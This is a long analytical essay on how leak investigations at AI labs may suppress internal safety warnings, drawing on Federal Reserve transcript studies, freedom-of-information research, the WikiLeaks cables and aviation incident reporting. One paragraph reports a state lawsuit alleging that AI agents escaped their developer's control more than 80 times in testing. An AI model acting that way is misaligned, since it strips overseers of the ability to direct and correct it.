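Labs have real secrets to protect. A stolen model could help criminals or a hostile government, and Aschenbrenner's own memo argued for tighter security. Employees may also speak more frankly when they trust their colleagues to keep the conversation private, so a lab that never investigated leaks would probably lose some of that frankness.

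Known investigations have mostly ended in dismissals. Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 people for sharing confidential information and expected to fire more. OpenAI's dismissals in 2024 and 2026 were far fewer but involved people who worked on safety. The public knows about these cases because the companies confirmed them or the employees spoke up. Nobody outside the labs knows how many investigations found nothing, or how many employees stopped raising concerns because of an investigation.

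Leak controls can make internal warnings less likely by reducing the number of people who know about a problem and by making each of them more afraid to mention it. In an invented example, ten people notice a fault in a model and each has a 30% chance of telling a senior manager. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 97%. That chance falls if fewer people know about the fault or if each is less likely to report it, and it falls further if both happen.

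| Chance that each person speaks up | Ten people know | Two people know |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 51% |
| 10% | 65% | 19% |

If ten people know about a fault, a lab can frighten most of them and still have a fair chance of hearing about it, but not if only two people know. So restricting a dangerous finding to very few people best protects it from outsiders but also makes it easiest for managers to miss, unless the lab takes particular care of those who know.

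Outside disclosure can help when managers ignore a warning or tell outsiders too little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, even a state with subpoena power may need employees to tell it what to ask for.

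A lab can investigate leaks without punishing staff for internal warnings if it handles leaks and warnings separately. Before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, it could ask directors who don't manage that person to review the evidence and check whether the lab has treated similar breaches the same way. The directors would also hear the concern.

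## How the Federal Reserve's debates changed when transcripts became public

In 1993, the members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that near-verbatim records of their past meetings existed, and that the public would probably read those records and future ones. This accident let researchers compare the committee's debates before and after the discovery, a kind of comparison they lack for AI labs.

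When full, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has seven governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional Reserve Banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only twelve vote at a time. Under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006, each meeting had two main debates. Members first described the state of the economy, mostly from remarks they had spent weeks preparing. Greenspan then proposed a policy, and the others had much less time to prepare their responses.

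### The tapes

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) recounts how the transcripts came to light. Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but kept a typed transcript of each meeting. Congressman Henry Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets, pressed the Fed to be more open. Most members learned of the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October 1993.

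Greenspan had told Congress that members could not work well if they feared publication of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". He expected the public record to become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though members had had good reason to expect this since November 1993.

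This history is useful to researchers because the committee did not choose the change in response to its own debates, and most members did not expect it. The older transcripts also show how people talked when they thought no outsider would read their words.

### Looking competent

Economists say people have *career concerns* when they care what outsiders think of their ability. A committee member with career concerns might respond to publication by preparing more, to sound well informed. They might also hide a disagreement, because being the only one who is wrong is embarrassing.

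*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between showing outsiders what an expert recommended and showing them how things turned out. In its model, showing them the result helps, but also showing them the recommendation can make the expert less honest.

We can see how by applying Prat's numbers to an imaginary forecaster. In this example, half of all forecasters are good and half are poor, and none knows which kind they are. A downturn comes half the time. A good forecaster's analysis always detects a coming downturn, but is a coin toss when none is coming. A poor forecaster's analysis is always a coin toss.

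In 800 forecasts, the analysis will point to a downturn 500 times and to calm 300 times. The calm signals are more reliable, since 200 of the 300 are right, compared with 300 of the 500 downturn signals. But only 100 of the 300 calm signals come from good forecasters, so a forecaster who reports calm tends to look worse. For a forecaster whose analysis points to calm, the table shows the percentage chance outsiders give to the forecaster being good, if they see the forecast and assume it is honest.

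| Public forecast | No downturn comes (2 in 3) | A downturn comes (1 in 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calm", the honest forecast | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| "Downturn", the false one | 50% | 67% | 56% |

Good forecasters never miss a downturn, so a forecaster who wrongly predicts calm must be a bad one. Predicting a downturn is therefore safer for a forecaster's reputation, even though that prediction is probably wrong. If all forecasters reason this way, they all predict a downturn. Their forecasts are then right 50% of the time instead of 62.5%, and outsiders learn nothing about which forecasters are good.

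If outsiders learn only whether the forecast was right, this forecaster does better by being honest, because "calm" is twice as likely to be right as "downturn".

The problem arises because one signal makes an expert look much cleverer than the other signal would. If good forecasters were also better at recognising calm, and raised a false alarm no more than a quarter of the time, they could be honest in public without harming their reputations. Prat shows that experts are more tempted to conform when outsiders are less likely to learn how a decision turned out, because their mistakes are then less likely to be noticed. A transcript published after five years, when readers know what the economy did, should therefore do less harm than one published the next day.

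### Fewer objections to the chairman

Official votes are a poor measure of disagreement on the FOMC, because members often voted for Greenspan's proposal after arguing against it. Meade (2005) therefore read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member spoke in favour of a higher or lower interest rate than Greenspan had proposed. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, for a total of about 178 objections among 1,205 recorded opinions.

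Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this kind of evidence from 72 meetings to compare the periods before and after the discovery. In their summary, they say members became less likely to challenge Greenspan once they knew the public would read their remarks. An earlier version of the study under the same title, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reported this for both interest rates and the committee's "bias", its stated leaning about future policy.

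Over the whole period, members raised only about two and a half objections per meeting. A drop from three per meeting before the change to two after it, for example, would mean that one person in a room of up to 19 had stopped objecting. That could still matter a good deal if the person was right.

The count also depends on how a reader classifies what people said. Meade originally put voiced disagreement at about 30%, compared with 7.5% in official votes. A revision long after the 2008 article lowered the figures for voiced disagreement, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact size of the effect.

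### How a program read the transcripts

Hansen, McMahon and Prat wanted to measure more than disagreement, so they used a *topic model*, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Nobody specifies the groups in advance. From the Greenspan-era transcripts, it produced 40 topics, including ones recognisably about inflation, trade and commodity prices.

The model treats each speech as a mixture of topics. The chance that any given word in a speech is *w* is each topic's share of the speech times the frequency of *w* in that topic, summed over all topics. If a member devotes 60% of a speech to inflation and 40% to trade, and "price" makes up 5% of the words in the inflation topic and 1% in the trade topic, then "price" should make up 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%, of the speech. The program estimates the shares from the words in the speech.

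The researchers then used Meade's record of objections to find the topics that best predicted disagreement with Greenspan. This let them measure how many of those topics a member covered, how closely the member followed colleagues' choice of topics, and how likely the member was to dissent. They also counted words, statements, questions and numbers.

In the four years after the change, the policy debate became more scripted. Members spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. These averages are hard to interpret because the economy also changed in the 1990s and central banking became more technical. The Fed had also begun to edit the transcripts lightly for readability, which could have removed some short interruptions.

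So the researchers compared junior members with senior ones. They expected publication to affect junior members more, because outsiders know less about how able they are and they still have reputations to make. Anything that affected everyone in a meeting equally, such as a recession or a new editing rule, would not change the difference between the two groups. The researchers measured seniority by years spent working in the Federal Reserve system and followed the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke.

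| Measure | Average change, all members | Change for a junior member relative to a colleague with 20 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic debate | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy debate | +45% | +78% |
| Statements, policy debate | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy debate | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Junior members seem to have prepared more for the economic debate, where they cited more figures and their choice of topics became less like their colleagues'. In the policy debate, where they had to react to Greenspan, they spoke up less often, kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to dissent. The drop in dissent was about three percentage points, which is not trivial on a committee whose members objected only about 15% of the time.

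The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions and interruptions. When Hansen and colleagues applied the same comparison to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, they again estimated less dissent among junior members, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Hansen and colleagues' own measure also showed no clear fall in dissent across the whole committee.

The evidence on preparation has a weakness too. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant did. Junior members' use of numbers in the economic debate appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly matching the 48% rise after the real change. The 47.5% estimate was very imprecise, and the researchers attributed it to noise because the other measures of quantitative talk showed no such pattern. But it suggests that the 48% rise could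 be partly due to chance or to a trend that had already begun.

### Influence on topics and influence on rates

If junior members prepared more but spoke less freely, their colleagues could have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which, using a measure of influence similar to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues later talk about the same topics, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves.

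By this measure, junior members gained influence relative to senior ones. Their influence on the committee's next meeting rose by 1% to 6%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. The researchers concluded that better preparation had probably outweighed the loss of candour.

Some of the gains between meetings may also reflect conformity rather than influence. If a junior member copied Greenspan's topics in March and Greenspan was still talking about them in May, the member would appear to have influenced him, and junior members did start to follow their colleagues more closely in the policy debate. Conformity is a weaker explanation for the gains within a single meeting, where the measure compares what a member said in the economic debate with what colleagues said later about policy. Junior members had become less like their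 colleagues in the economic debate, yet their influence on the committee as a whole still rose by about 2% to 7%.

A member can also get the committee to discuss a topic, such as house prices, without persuading anyone to raise interest rates. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in policy has historically passed almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. So junior members could have supplied much better information without changing many decisions, unless they changed the chair's mind.

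### Talk before the meeting

Members may also have moved their disagreements out of the recorded meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) argues that the committee settles potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. He notes that governors dissented in official votes 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but cast only 4 of the 76 dissents between 1994 and 2013, while Reserve Bank presidents cast the rest.

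The change is striking, and its timing is consistent with the publication of transcripts having caused it. But Greenspan had also been growing more dominant, especially among the governors, so they might have stopped dissenting even if the transcripts had stayed private.

Hansen and colleagues have a partial answer. The governors worked in the same buildings as Greenspan, whereas the presidents were spread around the country and had fewer chances to talk to him privately. When the researchers left out the governors, the main results became stronger. An open-government law also discourages the full committee from meeting privately in advance, but it doesn't stop two members from talking on the phone.

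If some of the argument moved elsewhere, the committee lost less candour than the transcripts suggest. A question that a Reserve Bank president asked Greenspan by phone instead of in a meeting would count as missing. The other members would still lose the chance to hear the answer or challenge it.

### A committee in the laboratory

An experiment can rule out most of these complications. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) put 132 students in Zurich into groups of two voters and an observer. The voters had to work out whether a coin toss had selected a red or a blue jar. Each voter saw a colour as a clue. A voter had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant the clue was always right. Otherwise it was right only 55% of the time. The voters declared a colour, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it.

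The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. The voters' pay rose with this estimate and did not depend on whether they were right. The researchers varied how much the observer could see.

| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
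| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Voters who changed their minds in front of an observer revealed that they had been poorly informed, so many stuck to their first answer. The effect was clearest when the jar was red and a well-informed voter disagreed with a poorly informed one. These pairs never got it wrong when the observer saw only the decision, but they got it wrong 45% of the time when the observer could watch the discussion, because the poorly informed voter often refused to give way.

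Red needed both votes, so members who stubbornly stuck to their positions made blue more likely to win. Groups under observation therefore made fewer mistakes when blue was correct and many more when it wasn't. An audience can make a committee's decisions more or less dangerous, depending partly on what happens when the members can't agree. An AI lab that releases a model unless everyone objects would make different mistakes from one that holds it back unless everyone approves.

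The experiment gives less reason to worry about the Fed than its title suggests. The FOMC already published its members' votes before 1993, so publishing transcripts moved it from the second row of the table to the third. In the experiment, that step raised the overall error rate by only 2.5 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the increase in errors came from showing the observer how each member voted, although the researchers' theory had predicted that publishing the votes alone would do no harm.

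Students guessing the colour of a jar for two hours also differ from central bankers who have known each other for years and care about the economy. Some students told the truth even when it cost them money, and people who care about the decision might do so more often.

### Were the decisions worse?

Greenspan had predicted that publishing the transcripts would make the meetings "nearly unproductive". LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) takes the opposite view. Counting questions and objections cannot settle the disagreement, because the objections a committee loses may include bad ones as well as good ones.

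In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) built a statistical model of how members form recommendations and fitted it to debates from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They agree that members dissented less on average once the transcripts were public. But they estimate that publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, although it made them less likely to do so in booms and more likely in recessions.

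Their explanation is that members also have biases, such as a habitual preference for low rates, which they must suppress if they want to look competent and impartial in public. The researchers estimate that the benefit of suppressing these biases generally outweighed the distortions. If they are right, losing some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 did no harm.

This is the most encouraging result for people who favour exposure, but it relies heavily on the model. Nobody can directly observe the right interest rate for a given month or a member's private beliefs, so the researchers infer both from patterns in what members recommended. Measuring the fall in questions and interruptions requires far fewer assumptions, because anyone can count them.

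### From transcripts to leaks

FOMC members knew when the Fed would publish their words and that readers would get nearly the whole meeting. An AI lab employee knows only that someone might leak a message, perhaps within days, and that the leaker or a journalist would choose which sentences to quote.

The uncertainty of leaks could make the effect smaller, because most messages at a lab never leave the company and people may stop thinking about the risk. But leaks can also happen quickly, which probably makes the effect worse. In Prat's model, experts have more reason to conform when readers can't yet tell who was right. Dario Amodei's memo about the Pentagon reached the press within a week, long before anyone could judge his predictions about OpenAI's safeguards.

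Selective quotation may also weaken the benefit that Hansen and colleagues found, which was better preparation. A Fed president who prepares thoroughly can expect future readers to see the figures as well as the conclusion, but a safety researcher who writes an equally careful memo may still see one alarming sentence from it in a headline. The researcher's best protection is to leave that sentence out, so the threat of leaks could lead to the same conformity as at the Fed with less of the improvement in preparation.

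The penalties also differ, because the Fed studies measure what people do when they fear looking foolish. A governor's full term is 14 years, and the Fed was unlikely to lose a contract over a five-year-old transcript. The studies therefore can't show how people would respond to a government that might punish their employer, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Ministries and diplomats are a closer parallel here, since their papers sometimes reach hostile readers quickly.

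The Fed's experience is a better guide to legal discovery than to leaks, because discovery also tends to expose internal writing years later and in larger quantities. But an FOMC member couldn't easily avoid the official meeting, where staff recorded every word, whereas an engineer who worries about a future lawsuit can talk to a colleague in person instead of writing.

Hansen and colleagues suggest designing meetings so that members still prepare but conform less, and cite the example of the Bank of England. Its interest-rate committee came to debate freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after eight years. A lab could similarly let its staff argue about a release in private and then require each decision-maker to write down their reasons for the board.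 This would protect the private discussion from routine publication, but not from a leak or a lawsuit.

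## Freedom of information laws and the WikiLeaks cables

Britain's Freedom of Information Act, in force since January 2005, lets anyone ask for records that officials wrote for each other. A civil servant can't tell which memos, if any, the public will read. In that respect, employees at AI labs are more like civil servants than like members of the Federal Reserve's committee.

### The exemption for policy advice

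According to the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016), which reviewed the Act, a public body normally has 20 working days to answer a written request. It can refuse under any of 24 exemptions, but for most of them it must still release the information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. Someone who is refused can appeal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then to a tribunal. Ministers can veto a release, and had done so seven times by 2016.

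Section 35 of the Act covers policymaking in government departments, including advice to ministers. Section 36 covers other material whose release would be likely to harm the conduct of public affairs. Both exemptions are meant to give officials a "safe space" to argue before a decision. The US Freedom of Information Act has a similar exemption for opinions and recommendations made before a decision, but it usually doesn't cover facts.

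Freedom of information laws don't cover a private lab's internal memos. They can cover what a lab sends to an agency, though most exempt trade secrets. Under California's SB 53, the risk summaries that labs must submit are exempt from the state's public records law.

British officials rarely had to defend their policy advice on appeal.

| Central government, 2005 to 2015 | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests received | Over 400,000 |
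| Requests in which officials withheld something | Over 90,000 |
| Uses of section 35 | Over 8,000 |
| Section 35 appeals decided by the Information Commissioner | 213 |
| Section 35 appeals decided by the first tribunal | 40 |

The Commissioner overturned 11 of the first 13 refusals, in 2006 and 2007, but only 3 of 29 in 2015. Officials who distrusted the exemption in the early years therefore had some reason for doing so. People seldom request such advice, but Burns and his colleagues thought this would do little to reassure someone writing a memo, who can't know which documents people will request.

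### Ministers' complaints and researchers' findings

Tony Blair, whose government introduced the Freedom of Information Act, called himself a "naive, foolish, irresponsible nincompoop" in his memoirs for doing so. David Cameron said the Act was "furring up the arteries of government", and Liz Truss wrote that it made meetings impossible, according to Civil Service World's *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*. Gus O'Donnell, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, told MPs in 2012 that ministers would find a medium the Act did not cover. "The cost of mobile phone bills goes up between ministers," he said, as Civil Service World reported at the time.

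Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit looked for this effect. For *The Impact of Freedom of Information on Whitehall* (Hazell and Glover, 2011), they spent two years studying how the Act had affected five features of central government, including its culture of secrecy, the neutrality of civil servants and its effectiveness. They interviewed officials and surveyed requesters. In *Disruptive or beneficial?*, Worthy and Hazell drew on this study and later projects on local government and Parliament. They reported no general chilling effect and found that, if anything, officials in central and local government were taking record-keeping more seriously.

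The researchers' evidence to MPs was more qualified. *The Post-Legislative Review of the Freedom of Information Act* (Carter, 2012) reports that they thought the Act had not harmed the advice itself, but that the records might be less full and frank. If so, later readers may not learn what advice ministers received.

Interviews are an imperfect way to learn whether officials avoided writing things down. Civil servants have a duty to keep proper records, so some may not admit to avoiding it, but officials who disliked the Act had reason to complain about it to a researcher. The interviews are probably better evidence about ordinary departmental work than about the few dozen people around a prime minister, where the complaints are strongest.

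In 2012, Parliament's Justice Committee examined whether the Freedom of Information Act had caused a chilling effect. It received 140 written submissions and heard 37 witnesses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information Debate* (2013). The committee criticised Blair for not appearing, according to *UK Committee Supports Modest Changes to FOI Law* (2012). When MPs pressed O'Donnell for examples of the effect, he offered one hypothetical case and one from the unusual coalition talks of 2010, according to Democratic Audit. The committee could not conclude "with any certainty" that the Act had caused a chilling effect.

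The committee did concede, according to Local Government Lawyer, that the most senior policymakers might have a problem, even if it was only one of perception. The perception matters because a minister who wrongly believes that a memo will become public may still decide not to write it. To address this, the committee proposed guidance explaining the existing protections to civil servants.

### The Burns commission and risk registers

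The Burns commission found that the Act was "generally working well", though many campaigners had expected it to weaken the Act because its members included two former home secretaries, Jack Straw and Michael Howard. It received more than 30,000 responses, of which 29,334 came through one campaign website. None came from a central government department, although it was the departments' candour that was in question.

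The commission's case for a safe space therefore relied more on reasoning than on measurement. The Information Commissioner's guidance said that the need for a safe space carried little weight once the government had made a decision. Burns and his colleagues objected that officials were unlikely to argue freely if their arguments could be released the day after a decision. Civil servants might also have to publicly defend policies they had privately opposed. The commission recommended changing the law so that a decision would not by itself weaken the protection, but the government did not legislate.

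The commission also looked at risk registers, which resemble the risk assessments that AI labs write. Officials typically score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, then combine the scores into a red, amber or green rating. Two of the seven ministerial vetoes had blocked the release of risk assessments, including one on a reorganisation of the National Health Service.

Kent County Council warned the commission that if risk registers were routinely released, people would keep risks "in their heads" and managers would face "nasty surprises". The Open Government Network, a campaign group, replied that projects go badly wrong when officials can quietly ignore a risk, and that publishing risks improves the debate. The commission found both concerns reasonable and recommended no special protection for the registers. It thought a serious danger to public health or life could justify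 releasing a register even if officials had written it in confidence.

### Other reasons to avoid writing

British ministers were making decisions informally before the Freedom of Information Act took effect in January 2005. In July 2004, Lord Butler's review of intelligence on Iraq criticised the "informality and circumscribed character" of the government's procedures. Blair's ministers may have been preparing for the new law, which Parliament had passed in 2000, but they also wanted to move quickly and feared leaks, and any of these motives could explain O'Donnell's phone bills.

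Messaging apps have made the causes even harder to separate, because people use them for convenience and the apps can delete messages automatically. But some officials have plainly had information requests in mind when deciding what to keep. At a hearing in January 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry showed a message in which Ken Thomson, a senior Scottish official, reminded colleagues that their chat was open to information requests and told them to "Know where the 'clear chat' button is". The message doesn't prove that anyone hid a decision, because Scottish government policy was to copy important points into the official record and then delete the chat.

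It is even harder to tell whether any of this made decisions worse. Worthy told a Canadian parliamentary committee that his team had found little effect on the quality of decisions, but that the Act could explain only a very small part of any change because so much else had changed too (openparliament.ca).

### Sweden's empty cabinets

Sweden has had a right of access to official documents since 1766, so there is no recent period without that right to use as a comparison. In 2004 Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former head of the national audit office, complained in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that citizens had a right to inspect empty cabinets. She argued that officials had responded to openness by not documenting important decisions and by throwing some records away.

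The historian Ylva Waldemarson, in *Openness and Elite Oral History* (2015), takes the complaint seriously but lists other causes. The government had adopted more informal procedures to speed up its work, officials used mobile phones more, and some decisions had moved to the European Union. She also cites a former civil servant's account of ministries clearing out informal notes, especially before elections.

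The law itself gives officials a reason to discard notes. *Åbenhed og fortrolighed i den ministerielle beslutningsproces*, a 2017 study by Fenger and Christensen for Denmark's Ministry of Justice, explains that Sweden has no exemption for policy advice, but internal notes and drafts generally don't count as official documents unless the authority archives them. Notes that add new facts to a case are an exception. A Swedish official can therefore write a blunt opinion for a colleague and keep it from the public by leaving it out of the archive. Missing records may mean that officials wrote candidly and then threw the papers away, which is bad for historians but does much less harm to the decision.

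For an older thesis, *The impact of Sweden's access laws of archives*, Yoos interviewed six Swedish archivists. They said that officials occasionally avoided writing things down and more often failed to register documents, but none thought this happened often enough to be a major problem. Six is a small sample, and archivists mainly see the documents that reach them, but they knew the files more directly than most of the people who complained about them.

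### Canada's oral culture

Canada's Access to Information Act dates from 1983 and lets officials withhold advice and recommendations for 20 years. Even so, successive information commissioners have complained of an "oral culture" in which officials avoid putting sensitive matters in writing.

The best-known example comes from a federal sponsorship programme of the 1990s that paid advertising firms large sums for little work. Chuck Guité, who managed it, told MPs that his team had deliberately kept very little on file. Justice John Gomery, who led the public inquiry, linked this to the wish to avoid access requests and recommended a legal duty to document decisions. In 2015, British Columbia's commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found that political staff had been "triple deleting" emails, also removing them from the folder where the system kept recoverable copies.

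Those cases show that some officials evade access laws, but investigators found them by following up suspicions. The archivists Badgley, Dixon and Dozois (2003) looked at more ordinary work in *In Search of the Chill*. They examined federal files from before and after 1983 and found little sign that the Act had changed record-keeping. Like the Federal Reserve studies, and unlike interviews, their method uses what officials wrote at the time. It still can't detect that a conversation replaced a memo unless the file has a visible gap.

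### The diplomatic cables

The policy-advice exemption offers no protection against a leak. On 28 November 2010, several newspapers and WikiLeaks, a website Julian Assange had founded to publish leaked documents, began publishing US diplomatic cables. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied 251,287 of them. More than half were unclassified, about 6% were secret and none were top secret. The newspapers removed some names to protect diplomats' sources, but WikiLeaks released the whole collection unredacted in September 2011.

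Manning could read the cables because government agencies had begun sharing more information after investigators faulted them for withholding it from each other before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The State Department had put many cables in a database accessible through the military's secret-level network, which had hundreds of thousands of users. If 500,000 people can read a collection and each has a one in a million chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%.

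The State Department responded by disconnecting the database from that network. The Pentagon restricted removable discs and drives, and in October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insiders who might leak. Diplomats could still write what they thought, but fewer people could read it. Some analysts and soldiers lost convenient access to reports that, after 2001, the government had decided they needed.

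A few diplomats lost their posts over candid reporting to their own government, which was part of their job. Carlos Pascual resigned as ambassador to Mexico in March 2011 after President Felipe Calderón complained about cables that criticised Mexico's security forces. Ecuador expelled Ambassador Heather Hodges the next month over a cable about police corruption.

Officials disagreed about the wider damage. Within days of publication, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, called the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest", because other governments deal with the United States out of self-interest. He could not yet know much about the long-term effects. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, testified at Manning's sentencing in 2013 that foreign contacts had become less willing to speak frankly. Prosecutors had called him to show harm, and he could not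 measure what people had stopped telling him. Neither statement shows whether American diplomats wrote less bluntly, and researchers can't easily check because most later cables remain secret.

Outsiders learned a good deal from the cables, and some of it reflected well on the State Department. The historian Timothy Garton Ash wrote that his opinion of the department had "gone up several notches" after reading them. Farrell and Finnemore argued in *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013) that leaks hurt the United States mainly by making it harder to say one thing and do another. On that view, much of the damage came from the government's conduct, and the government could repair some of it by acting more consistently with what it says.

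A later British leak more closely resembles the situation of an AI lab that depends on a government's goodwill. In July 2019 the *Mail on Sunday* published cables in which Kim Darroch, the ambassador in Washington, described the Trump administration as "inept". President Trump said he would no longer deal with Darroch, who resigned within days. British ministers defended his right to report honestly, but their support could not restore his ability to work with the administration.

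### Assange's argument

Assange set out a theory of leaks in *Conspiracy as Governance*, written in late 2006, four years before the cables. He described an authoritarian government as a network of people who conspire to keep power, and compared it to nails in a board joined by twine. Each nail is a conspirator, and each length of twine is a channel for information, thicker for more important links. He argued that the group's power depends on how much information flows through the whole network, so an opponent can weaken it by cutting links without removing anybody.

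The effect can be large. Twenty people who all talk to each other have 190 links between them. If fear of leaks splits them into two separate groups of ten, each group has 45 links, so the total falls to 90.

At the end of December 2006, Assange wrote that the more "secretive or unjust" an organisation is, the more leaks cause "fear and paranoia" among its leaders. He argued that the leaders then restrict their own communication, a burden he called a "secrecy tax", and become slower to adapt than their opponents. An open and just organisation has less to hide, so it restricts its communication less.

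Most of the mechanism Assange described is plausible, and the American reaction to the cables fits it. His premise that leaks hurt unjust organizations most is much weaker. He is right that wrongdoing gives employees a reason to leak and makes the leak more damaging. Manning said she wanted a public debate about what she had seen. But leakers also need access, and Manning had it because the US government shared its reports widely internally. A harsher government that shared less and punished leakers more severely would have been safer from her.

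A leak also exposes more when an organization has written more candidly. Guité's team had little in writing to leak, while an honest embassy that documented a foreign ruler's corruption had a great deal. Some cables did hurt the corrupt people they described. American diplomats' descriptions of the Tunisian president's family spread in Tunisia shortly before protesters drove him from power in January 2011, though unemployment and police abuse had given people enough reason to revolt. Even in that case, the leak also harmed the diplomats who had told the truth.

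Assange's theory also leaves out who reads the leak. Darroch lost his post because the president he had criticised could make his job impossible, not because Britain's foreign service was unjust. Similarly, a hostile official can use a lab's alarming documents against it, and a lab that tests its models thoroughly will have more of them than a careless competitor. If that lab then becomes more secretive internally, it will get worse at noticing dangers in its own models, and the public may be harmed as a result. Assange wanted unjust governments to think less clearly so that their opponents could replace them. Few people would want a company to think less clearly while testing a dangerous model, even if they distrusted its leaders.

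### Which findings apply to leaks

The British, Swedish and Canadian research is about legal disclosure, whereas the cables were leaked, and writers have different things to fear from each.

| | Information laws | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for advice | An exemption, or a rule that keeps drafts out of the public record | None after the text is out |
| Who chooses what comes out | Officials first, then a regulator or court | The leaker, then a journalist or website |
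| Main evidence | Interviews, surveys and old files | Changes in access, and testimony from diplomats |
| Effect on candour | Little sign of a general loss, with some evasion among senior officials and political staff | Fewer readers and possibly warier sources, with the effect on writing unmeasured |

Officials may have kept writing frankly because section 35 usually protected their advice, so the British research gives a lab's leaders little reassurance about leaks. It is more useful to lawmakers who want to see labs' risk assessments. They can require disclosure without expecting staff to stop writing, provided they protect early arguments and let an independent body decide what the public needs to know.

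## Protected error reporting in aviation and medicine

Regulators who want to hear about dangers can promise to limit how a report will be used against the person who wrote it. US aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines.

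### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, set up a reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had handed the reports to NASA, because it expected people to tell more to an agency that could not punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form describing a hazard or a mistake. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
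2. NASA screens the report. It sends information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and information about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report.
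5. It passes urgent hazards to the FAA and publishes regular findings for the aviation industry and the public.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still act if it learns of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The pilot can then avoid a fine or suspension by proving that he or she reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The returned strip is the proof, so the pilot has the only document linking him or her to the report.

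This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It can therefore cover a pilot who misheard an instruction, but not one who deliberately flew low over a friend's house. Even when the waiver applies, the FAA may record that a violation occurred.

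NASA (2017) counted more than 1.3 million confidential aviation safety reports since 1976, and the FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Flying became much safer over the same period, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. NASA can't use the reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

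### Denmark's law of 2001

In 1997 a freedom of information ruling forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of pilots' reports. Christensen, one of the regulator's directors, says in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Accident investigators also stopped giving it extra information. Two annual totals can't rule out other causes, but the drop followed a change in who could read the reports, and Christensen mentions no new punishment.

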